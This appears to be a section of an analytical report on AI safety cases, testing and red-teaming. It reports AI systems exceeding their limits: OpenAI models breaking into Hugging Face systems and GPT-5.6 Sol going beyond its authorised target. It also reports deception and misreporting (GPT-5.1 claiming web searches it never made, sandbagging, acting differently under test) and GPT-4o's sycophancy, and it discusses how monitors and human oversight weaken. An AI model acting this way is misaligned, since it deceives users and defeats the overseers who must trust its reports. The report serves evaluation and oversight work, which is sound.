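Reviewers have carried out all three attacks on a real safety case. In 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm within the company by scheming (covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend). For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026), six people examined the argument for about one day a week over three months. Each first read it alone, so that they would not pick up one another's doubts. Two of them later took one branch of the argument each, checked every step, and then criticised each other's work.

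DeepMind made two main claims. The first was that a model can cause severe harm by scheming only if it has both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. Situational awareness roughly means that a model knows what it is and how people deploy and oversee it, and can use that knowledge. The second claim was that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If both claims are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming.

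The reviewers disputed the premise about stealth by citing two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases an ordinary change went through a privileged channel and the usual checks failed to stop it, even though nobody had to hide anything.

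How well these examples work depends on what severe harm means, which the safety case did not define. The reviewers settled on losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the $1 billion threshold. In other work, DeepMind described severe harm as harm on a scale that affects humanity, and even the CrowdStrike failure might not meet that standard. The accidents also don't show how often a scheming model would succeed. But DeepMind relied on the premise that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the CrowdStrike failure is a clear counterexample under the reviewers' definition.

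The reviewers also doubted the evidence for that premise. DeepMind had labelled it "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph stating that oversight had historically prevented all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. It contained no formal threat model or worked examples. A reader who only checked that every claim had evidence next to it would have missed this gap.

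DeepMind also did not prove that the model wasn't sandbagging (deliberately performing badly) on the tests. Proof may be a lot to ask for, but a model would need some stealth and situational awareness to sandbag well, and the tests were meant to measure those abilities. A model that lacks them would probably score low, but a model that has them could also score low by hiding them. The more plausible it is that the model is hiding these abilities, the weaker a low score is as evidence that it lacks them.

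Finally, the reviewers accepted the results and asked how strongly those results supported the conclusion. They judged that the stealth tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks. The tests gave only weak support to the claim that the model lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. The reviewers reached the same two judgments about situational awareness. They did not assign probabilities, because these would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two people who did this part found the exercise useful for their own thinking, but not the output directly useful.

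The stated context lacked much of what the reviewers wanted to know. They could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Chrome. The argument had no clear expiry date either, although it relies on the claim that the model lacks certain abilities, including situational awareness. The developer has a commercial reason to build that ability because it makes a product more useful.

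DeepMind listed several defeaters, or reasons the safety case might fail, but said the case would still hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues objected that the case lacked both an estimate of the remaining risk and a justification for accepting it. Writing an assumption down makes it easier to challenge, but it is still optimistic if nobody has tested it or planned for its failure.

The review does not report that DeepMind changed anything as a result. The company clarified its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. It is also unclear whether the safety case played any part in the decision to deploy the model or was only a research exercise, so it is hard to say what a change would have looked like. The reviewers had limited contact with DeepMind, which they contrast with METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports. They say that in a closer exchange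 they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information, instead of spending part of the project's roughly four person-months filling the gaps themselves.

They also praised DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise. Most public justifications for releasing a frontier model are less explicit, so a reviewer would find fewer specific faults in them but have no better reason to trust them.

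### When a human stands in for an AI

One assumption in the DeepMind case becomes visible only when someone writes out every step of the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the case around an imaginary company, RobotCorp, that wants a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people.

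The safety argument starts with the claim that human employees under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. It then replaces the employee with an AI agent, which requires assuming that human stealth is equivalent to AI stealth and that oversight works as well on the agent as on the employee. Neither assumption had adequate evidence. Even an agent less stealthy than the best human saboteur can write more code than reviewers can read, act faster than they can respond, and split a flaw across several changes that each look harmless.

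Safety arguments often need simplifications, so Barrett and colleagues asked whether these were close enough to the truth to be useful. They examined four, including both replacements, and found that none was close enough. They recorded three as defeaters. The fourth, the assumption about oversight, had already been replaced by a different claim.

They dropped the assumption because it contained no quantity, so no measurement could have counted against it, and not because they had shown that oversight works worse on an AI. They replaced it with a claim that RobotCorp could test and find false. The new claim is about the share of deliberately planted harmful changes that RobotCorp's checks would catch before the code became part of a product, with few enough false alarms for the developers to tolerate. The checks have to work against an imagined adversary who writes code at least as well as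 RobotCorp's best reviewer and has read the whole review process.

The new claim assumes that the checks don't all miss the same things. The study lists the possibility that they do as an open defeater of high severity, and proposes measuring how much the tools' mistakes overlap.

RobotCorp also needs to withdraw the agent in time. Its argument includes the claim that, once the company confirms scheming, it can suspend the agent and remove everything the agent has contributed since the last verified version of the code. The study raises three objections about timing:

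| Objection | RobotCorp's answer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful code could reach a product before anyone responds | Check all code before it joins the product, and quarantine the agent's earlier work if a later check finds a problem | Code found late stays in the product until the quarantine |
| The agent could become more capable during the three months that the argument covers | Tie the argument to one model version, one harness and one set of permissions, and let a changed agent only propose code until it passes the tests again | Whether the repeated tests would detect the new capability |
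| Suspending the agent does nothing about robots already sold | Audit the software in those robots and recall them if necessary, with physical limits on the robots as a further safeguard | Code that passes the checks and the audit and gets past the physical limits |

The first answer would also help the company with the coding agent. The company's argument requires three steps to finish within the response window because the agent keeps working while the engineer decides. If the agent had to wait for a check before any command that could destroy data, a slow decision would delay the customer's work but not use up the response window. The company would still have to show that it could recognise such commands.

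At the start of the exercise, RobotCorp planned to deploy the agent for general use. The team then limited it to product developers and added the code checks and physical limits. Finally, instead of deciding to deploy the agent, the team had to decide whether to pay for developing the controls and gathering evidence. The people who made these changes were playing roles over 12 weeks, with no customers waiting and no revenue at stake. The exercise shows how a review can change a plan, but it doesn't show that the revised plan is safe, because the team had no test results for the new controls.

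The exercise also produced a precise number with little support. RobotCorp's main claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. The limits for each source of harm are 1 in 20,000 for human malice and 1 in 40,000 each for scheming and mistakes. These add up correctly, but Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they never derived the total.

DeepMind's case would have been of limited use to a real RobotCorp even if it had been sound. RobotCorp counts a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty as unacceptable, which is far stricter than any reading of "severe harm". RobotCorp would also get the model without Google's staff and procedures for overseeing it.

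### Whether developers state their assumptions

A reviewer can challenge an assumption more easily if the developer has written it down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) checked whether developers commit to doing so, as part of scoring the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. One criterion is whether a framework clearly outlines the assumptions behind the company's assurance processes, which are its ways of showing that a model will not cause harm even if it has dangerous capabilities. A framework scores 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 25% if it addresses it partially, and 50% if it addresses it moderately, with important gaps.

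| Developer | Stating assumptions | Whole framework |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 20% |
| Meta | 25% | 21% |
| Anthropic | 10% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 33% |
| G42 | 10% | 24% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 18% |
| Amazon | 10% | 18% |
| Magic | 10% | 11% |
| xAI | 0% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 16% |
| Naver | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 8% |

DeepMind came first because its framework explicitly says that assurance processes depend on assumptions, such as how a model is inclined to behave. It does not state the assumptions behind any particular process. Meta acknowledges, less directly, that deception could make test results unreliable.

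The scores in the two columns don't rise and fall together, partly because of the weights. The criterion on assumptions makes up a fifth of the score for assurance processes but only 0.75% of the total, so a company could go from 0% to 100% on stating its assumptions and raise its overall score by less than one point. The individual criterion is therefore a better guide than the ranking to whether a framework's reasoning is open to challenge.

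Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the frameworks, so a developer might examine its assumptions carefully in private, or state them in the safety case for one model, and still score zero. The scores can also go out of date. Anthropic's are for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026. SaferAI, where the researchers work, helped G42 write its framework, although G42 scored no better than most on this criterion. The scores do show that in most cases an outsider with only the framework could not have begun the kind of review that DeepMind's safety case received.

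### The danger of confirming what the authors believe

Some AI safety researchers doubt that developers should write safety cases. Greenblatt, whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, argues that the format harms people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Confirmation bias could cause this harm, since a team that has to show that a system is safe may stop investigating once every claim has some support. The finished document can then make the team more confident than the evidence justifies. Bowen and colleagues similarly worry that a developer could stop testing once it has one compelling argument.

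Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that is only a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision someone has already made. Feakins and colleagues agree that AI safety cases could become this, but they blame the timing. In established practice, engineers start the safety case when development begins, use it to decide how to reduce each hazard, and update it until the system is retired. AI developers have mostly written it after the model exists, to justify deployment. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which engineers test for bird strikes. They argue that a plane is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its design, not merely because it passed its tests.

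Starting early gives a developer more options. A team that identifies help with biological weapons as a hazard before training can change the training data, but a team that identifies it a week before release can only add safeguards, restrict access or delay. Clymer and colleagues' framework for AI safety cases focuses on deployment decisions, though they note that developers could adapt it to decide whether to continue training. Feakins and colleagues object that this still treats connected stages of a model's life as separate.

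Starting early does not remove the bias, because a team can keep confirming its beliefs for years. A longer process gives the team more chances to find an unwelcome result, but someone has to be looking for one and be able to change the design when it appears.

Another remedy is to ask someone to argue the opposite. Following Leveson, the reviewers of DeepMind's case set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the original. In the first, they argued that the tests could not establish that the model lacked the two abilities. In the second, they criticised the reliance on human oversight, since overseers can become tired, hurried or too trusting of a machine. In the third, they argued that tests of a product are never enough without evidence about the organisation that makes it and the process it follows.

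Feakins and colleagues are sceptical of a related method called the risk case, which some AI researchers want to use alongside the safety case. They point out that its inventors meant it to replace the safety case, and that authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected it. This objection is weaker against counter-cases, because a counter-case responds to an existing argument rather than replacing it. But people trying to prove that a system is dangerous can also be biased. The DeepMind reviewers may have shown a little of this bias when they used Knight Capital, whose loss fell short of their own threshold for severe harm.

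The RobotCorp study checked whether its safety case seemed more coherent than it should because someone had left out awkward facts, smoothed over disagreement, or narrowed what the argument covered. This check found nothing. A separate check for contradictions found that the safety case still used DeepMind's inability argument to build confidence, although other parts of the study called that argument flawed. The study says a future version will remove it.

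Other tests are designed for the person who has to approve the release. In one, an expert plants an error in the safety case and asks the decision-maker to find it. In another, the expert asks which claims would fail if a particular piece of evidence turned out to be unreliable, and the decision-maker has to predict them before seeing the answer. Nobody has yet tried these tests on a real decision-maker. They would take little effort to try, and could show decision-makers before the release that they had missed an error, such as the assumption that a two-hour backup cycle gives a two-hour response window.

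The problem is harder when AI systems help to write the argument or the evidence. A coding agent may write the tests that its developers later cite as proof that its code is safe. In RobotCorp's safety case, nothing the agent has written counts as evidence until a separate check confirms it, and tools the agent helped to build don't count as independent checks. Under the same rule, if the agent had written the 50 planted sessions in the withdrawal argument, they would not count until someone had independently checked that they were realistic.

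## Will conditions after release match those in the tests?

The company with the coding agent tried it for a month with 20 customers and wants to draw conclusions about a year with 200. In its safety argument, the company assumes conditions will stay much the same, but this could be wrong in four ways. Heavier use gives rare failures more chances to occur. Customers may supervise the agent less closely as they get used to it. The agent may become more capable if someone connects it to better software. It may also behave differently once its situation no longer looks like a test.

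### Rare failures in heavy use

Suppose that the company runs the agent on 10,000 test tasks and it never issues a destructive command. If the agent fails with probability p on each task, and one failure doesn't make another more likely, the chance of seeing no failures in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

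(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The statistical rule of three implies that if 10,000 tests produce no failures, the failure rate is at most 0.03%, with 95% confidence. At a million uses a day, a rate of 0.03% would mean 300 failures a day.

The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate, so the true rate may be far lower, or even zero. But a clean result is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent that failed 100 times in a million uses would still get through 10,000 tests without a failure more than a third of the time. To lower the limit to one failure a day at a million daily uses, the company would need three million clean tests. To lower it to one failure a year, it would need about 1.1 billion.

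The earlier limits for the 50 planted sessions and the 20 pilot customers come from solving the same equation exactly, because the approximation is less accurate for small samples.

The rule also holds only if the checker recognises every failure in the test. If the checker misses half of them, the limit doubles to 0.06%, or 600 failures a day. If the 10,000 tasks are 100 tasks with small changes of wording, the effective sample size may be closer to 100, which would put the limit near 3%.

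Counting failures also ignores how close the model came to failing the tests it passed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information to predict what will happen on a larger scale. They give a model the same query many times and measure the query's elicitation probability, which is the share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour. A query that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts will nearly always look safe to someone who tries it once.

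Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. A larger sample will usually contain a worse query, and Jones and colleagues found that the worst query's probability tends to rise along a regular curve as the sample grows. If that probability is p, −ln p shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The researchers fit the curve to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

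In a simplified version for the coding agent, suppose that the riskiest of 100 tasks leads to a destructive command once in 1,000 runs, and the riskiest of 1,000 tasks does so once in 100 runs. −ln p has then fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in tasks, it will be about 3.1 for 10,000 tasks and 2.0 for 100,000, or probabilities of about 5% and 13%. So the company should expect the riskiest of 100,000 tasks to lead to a destructive command in about one run in eight, compared with one in 100 for the riskiest task in its own tests.

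Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on automated attempts to get dangerous chemical and biological information out of Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of their forecasts for the riskiest query were that close. The method's forecasts were too low, the more dangerous mistake, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

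A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Some forecasts were off by much more, and the average error for the riskiest query was a factor of about 50. Most of the large errors must have involved very small probabilities, though, because the average absolute difference was below two percentage points.

Agents would be harder to test in this way than chatbots. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a particular harmful sentence without generating thousands of answers, but the coding agent's company would have to run each task hundreds of times. Jones and colleagues also tested increases of at most a thousandfold in the number of queries, and drew the small and large sets from the same source. Their results therefore give no evidence about what happens when users start asking for different things,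 or when attackers learn from failed attempts.

### Users who stop checking

The coding agent's plan assumes that customers will keep human approval on. Anthropic has published evidence on this from its own coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asked users to approve each action. According to notes on the February 2026 study at jc-aiwiki, use of full automatic approval rose from 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% among people with 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

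Anthropic's summary in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* suggests that experienced users stop reviewing every action and instead step in when they think they need to. This may be a better use of their attention, but they can no longer stop a command before it runs by refusing to approve it. They have to notice the problem after the agent has started, which may be too late if the command deletes a database.

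The figures don't prove that experience makes people more trusting. People who dislike automatic approval may give up on the agent before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group behind. Anthropic also notes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026) that some users may be adjusting the product to their preferences as they get to know it. The reason makes little difference to the coding agent's plan, because in each case fewer of the remaining customers check commands in advance.

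The same study found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. A typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds, so a company that tracked only the typical case would have missed the change. The increase was also smooth across model releases, so a developer that repeats its tests only when it has a new model could miss it too.

Even customers who keep approval on may not be checking much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and suggests that manual review can become a habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the point at which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

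The 97% approval rate alone can't show whether the engineers are paying attention, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose one of 1,000 requests is dangerous. A careful engineer who rejects it along with 29 clumsy requests would have the same 97% approval rate as a careless engineer who approves it and rejects 30 clumsy ones. The company could tell them apart by planting a few dangerous requests in a copy of the customer's system and counting how many each engineer rejects.

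Anthropic responded by making "auto mode", which lets the agent work for longer without asking, the default on several plans. The company says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, so the change may have made the product safer. But a business might have written "our staff approve each command" into its safety plan because that was the previous default. The change could then have made that statement false without anyone at the business deciding anything.

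Oversight can also weaken inside the developer. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes a hazard analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI. They expect exceptions to access rules to pile up, and staff to trim monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real, through decisions that each seem sensible. An agent's own code also becomes part of what it reads for its next task and what reviewers regard as normal, so if the agent has a consistent blind spot, it can end up in the tests meant to catch it. The researchers worked from public documents about three developers, so they identified ways oversight could weaken but didn't measure how often it does.

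### The same model in a different harness

An AI model's abilities depend partly on the harness, though developers often describe them as properties of the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a clear example from September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, published results for GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses on the same day. The best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

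Both harnesses gave the model the information it needed to solve each game. In the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. In the other, called the Provider Adapter, it also kept its internal reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condensed long histories so that they still fitted. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

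| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model did far better in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at maximum effort. Its best run in the Provider Adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. So someone who took the standard result as the most the model could do would have greatly underestimated it, and users would have had a financial reason to choose the Provider Adapter.

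ARC Prize says the two results serve different purposes. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. A reviewer who wants to know what customers will be able to do needs the Provider Adapter result.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared scores from different harnesses. They set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. Astra's score was about eight times Sol's when both used the same harness, but this comparison makes it look almost 13 times as high. Sol's score also depended on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the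 model's reasoning and condensing its history tripled the result.

A harness probably matters more in long games than in tests with short answers, so a reviewer shouldn't expect every score to change this much. But coding agents also do long tasks. If a customer adds software that lets an agent remember earlier sessions, the developer's tests may no longer apply to that customer's version. The developer could test the agent in the strongest harness it expects a customer to build, or forbid changes to the harness and check that customers comply.

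When a developer replaces the model, the software around it may become out of date. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that the monitor will keep judging the new model by the old one's behaviour until someone updates the rules.

### OpenAI's claim of a hundredfold reduction

A harness can also restrain a model. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a cybersecurity test without the safeguards that OpenAI gives to customers. OpenAI then built a new test to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure that is not part of its task. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the rate can fall to less than one per cent of the baseline when the model runs in the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, with the Codex system prompt (standing instructions to the model).

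A reduction is plausible, because the Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and the baseline prompt was shorter and more general. The size of the reduction is much less certain. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says that the rate "can drop" this far, but it doesn't give the number of runs or the two rates it compared. It also changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show which of them lowered the rate.

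Even a hundredfold reduction could leave a serious risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time. If the baseline in the retrospective experiments was similar, a hundredfold reduction would leave a rate of 0.48%, or about five attacks in every 1,000 such tasks. By the rule of three, OpenAI would need about 625 runs without an attack to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.48%.

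OpenAI also designed the test knowing what had gone wrong in the incident, so the result shows that the production setup restrains a kind of behaviour the company had already seen. It is weaker evidence about new kinds of behaviour. The conditions of the incident were unusual as well. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among these 198. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers can. Customers may give an agent fewer impossible tasks, but the coding agent's company would have to measure how many before relying on that.

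The reduction may not carry over to another model either. OpenAI reports results with and without Auto-review, a safeguard in which a second model checks risky actions. On an internal test of safety in computer use, Auto-review cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of bad outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3%, a fivefold reduction. It cut GPT-6 Astra's rate by only a quarter, from 2.4% to 1.8%. Astra is much safer on this test in both conditions, but a developer who expected another fivefold reduction would have overestimated the safeguard's effect. A reviewer also should not multiply the effects of several safeguards, since they may fail together.

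If OpenAI's figure is right, a model that attacks other systems once in 1,000 tasks with the safeguards might do so more than 100 times in 1,000 without them. The incident happened inside the company, without those safeguards. A developer therefore needs separate evidence for each setting in which people will use the model, including the developer's own research.

### When a model can recognise the test

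A model might also behave differently in a test because it can tell that it is in one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI researchers asked a model during standard safety tests whether it was being tested, and it said yes 98.9% to 100% of the time. This doesn't show that the model was thinking about tests before it was asked. A model that always said yes would also score 100%, so the figure is informative only when compared with the model's answers in real conversations.

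A model can behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI reports on models with high rates of metagaming, which roughly means reasoning about what a test is for and how to do well on it. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what the model thinks the test is measuring. For example, a model that believes it is taking a test of skill might ignore a warning in order to finish the task.

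Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use. A reviewer could therefore use such a test to choose the safer of two models without relying on it to predict how often either will misbehave.

Tests also become easier to recognise. OpenAI observes that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, because newer models are better at spotting inconsistencies. If the coding agent's company reuses its 50 planted sessions for every new version, a stable score might mean that the agent is as safe as before or that it has learned to recognise the sessions.

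One remedy is to test a new model on real conversations. In a method called Deployment Simulation, OpenAI researchers took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had an unreleased model write the next response. They could then count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurred and compare the results with real use after release. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and looked at 20 kinds of misbehaviour in four models.

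The researchers tested whether the method could predict if a problem would become more or less common in the next model. For problems whose frequency changed significantly, it was right 92% of the time, while standard tests were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. For one of the four models, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before seeing any data from real use. They analysed the other three after the outcomes were known, so those results are weaker evidence.

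The method can also find problems that nobody was looking for. GPT-5.1 had used its browser as a calculator while telling users it had searched the web. The researchers say a replay would have caught this before release.

The Decoder describes the replays as harder for a model to recognise than standard tests, which is consistent with their better predictions. This advantage is smaller for agents. A replayed agent may issue a command that the original agent never issued, so there is no record of the response. OpenAI has another language model invent the response from a snapshot of the code and the recorded commands. If the invented response is inconsistent with what came before, the agent may notice.

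A replay contains only the requests that people made of an earlier model, so it leaves out the bigger tasks they will try once they learn that the new model can do more. A single new response also cannot show how the user would have reacted to it. Replays on this scale still miss rare failures. If a model produced no failures in all 1.3 million conversations, the rule of three would still allow about two failures per million uses.

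The coding agent's company could replay sessions from its pilot before each update. This would test the update well on the first 20 customers' work, but much less well on the work of the other 180.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In one well-documented case, a model's tests missed a fault that was neither rare nor hidden. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

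OpenAI reviewed the update before releasing it. It tested the new model on sets of questions about mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness, and treated the scores as a guide to how useful the model would be. Experienced staff also talked to each new model before launch, in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks", to catch problems that automated tests might miss.

Users noticed quickly. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted on 27 April that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI began to withdraw the update the next day.

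A larger sample would probably not have helped. If ordinary users could see the problem within two days, a few thousand test conversations should have contained many examples. But testers might not have counted them as failures, because a flattering answer can be correct, fluent and popular, and a test that scores those qualities will record it as a success.

Training had a similar weakness. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI had given too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings and underestimated how their preferences develop over time. The company had in effect assumed that answers people like now are good for them. That assumption fails most clearly when someone is angry or unwell and wants encouragement to do something rash.

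The mistake was more serious because there were so many users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reported 500 million a week, so advice that harmed one weekly user in 100,000 would have harmed 5,000 people. Withdrawing the update did not remove the underlying tendency. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the whole industry has this problem, and that fully solving it would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train their models.

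### What to ask about a test result

Suppose that the coding agent's company brings a reviewer the result from the start of this section, 10,000 test tasks without a destructive command. The reviewer could ask the following questions:

| Question | What would count as a good answer |
|---|---|
| How many failures could there still be in real use? | If 200 customers each run 50 tasks a day, up to three failures a day |
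| What would the test not have counted as a failure? | A list of harms, including slow ones such as backups that the agent has quietly stopped making |
| Who or what decided whether each run had failed? | The share of deliberately planted failures that the checker caught |
| Where did the tasks come from? | Real sessions from the pilot, plus tasks from customers who did not take part in it |
| How closely were people supervising the agent? | A separate result with human approval turned off |
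| Which harness, prompt and safeguards did the agent have? | Results for the strongest harness that customers could build, and with each safeguard removed in turn |
| Could the agent tell that it was in a test? | A comparison with replayed sessions and, after release, with real ones |
| When will the result stop being valid? | A list of changes that require a new test, such as a new model, a new tool or twice as many tasks |

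The reviewer should settle the second question before the company pays for more tests. Running ten times as many tasks would lower the upper limit on failures from three a day to about one every three days, but only for the kinds of failure that the test counts.

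## What can red-teaming reveal about the plan as well as the model?

The coding agent's company chose its own 10,000 test tasks, so its clean result covers only the failures those tasks could bring out. Red-teaming looks for weaknesses by having people or AI systems attack a model, its safeguards or a plan, and the choice of target determines what a developer can learn.

A red team that targets the model tries to make it do something it shouldn't. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models while they learned to resist. OpenAI says this made GPT-5.6 its most robust release. But the company aimed most of the work at one class of attack, so the result is much weaker evidence of robustness to other classes.

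A red team can test safeguards by trying to get harmful behaviour past them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, reports that its members test safeguards both singly and together. Testing them singly shows which are weak, and testing them together can expose faults that arise even when each one works properly. The Forum's report leaves out organisational security, risk governance and safety culture, so a developer could follow it closely without learning, for example, whether a manager would answer a call at night.

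A red team that attacks the plan tests the developer's assumptions about what people will do. For example, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Attacks on the model and the monitor can show whether there would be an alert, but only an exercise with the staff can show whether they would stop an expensive training run after half an hour while still unsure what has happened.

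OpenAI has tested part of this arrangement by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment. The replay tested only the monitor, since staff didn't have to make any decisions during it.

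| Target | Task for the red team | What success establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Make the agent issue a destructive command | The agent can do this in the harness that the team used | Whether the safeguards would stop the command |
| The safeguards | Get a destructive command past human approval and the second model | Both safeguards can miss the same command | Whether staff would limit the harm |
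| The plan | Make the engineer's decision come too late | The company can fail to respond in time | How often this would happen in a year |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* distinguishes between means, motive and opportunity. Means are what a developer's AI agents could do, motive is whether they might try it, and opportunity depends on the safeguards around them. If a company halves the night shift that monitors its agents, the agents have more opportunity, but no test of the model would detect the difference because the model hasn't changed.

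### Attacking a plan

The company starts by choosing one assumption that its safety argument depends on. For the coding agent, this could be the promise that an engineer will review every flag within an hour. The argument allows 5 minutes for a flag and 5 minutes to stop the agent, out of a response window of 120 minutes. A decision that takes more than an hour breaks the promise, and by these figures a decision that takes more than 110 minutes comes too late to prevent the harm.

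The red team's task is to make the assumption false, in this case by getting one harmful session to wait more than 110 minutes for a decision. If the company only asked the team to "evaluate the response process", the team could do so without putting the process under strain.

Next, the company decides what access the red team gets and for how long. It might provide the plan, the duty rota and three invented customers on copies of real systems, for two weeks that include both weekends. Knowing the rota lets the team pick the worst moment, which is a fair test because an accidental failure can also happen on a bad night. The staff know there will be an exercise this quarter but not when, and a referee can stop it if a real alert arrives.

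An observer records how long people take and what they do, including what the engineer looks up, whom she calls, and whether she guesses that the emergency is an exercise. People, like models, may behave differently when they recognise a test, so a fast response from an engineer who had guessed is weaker evidence of how fast she would respond to a real emergency.

Before the exercise begins, the company writes down what result would delay the release. For example, it might delay if any decision on a harmful session takes more than 110 minutes, or if more than one decision in 20 takes over an hour. Someone other than the release manager should apply the rule. Otherwise it will be tempting to excuse a bad result on the grounds that the engineer was new or it was a Sunday.

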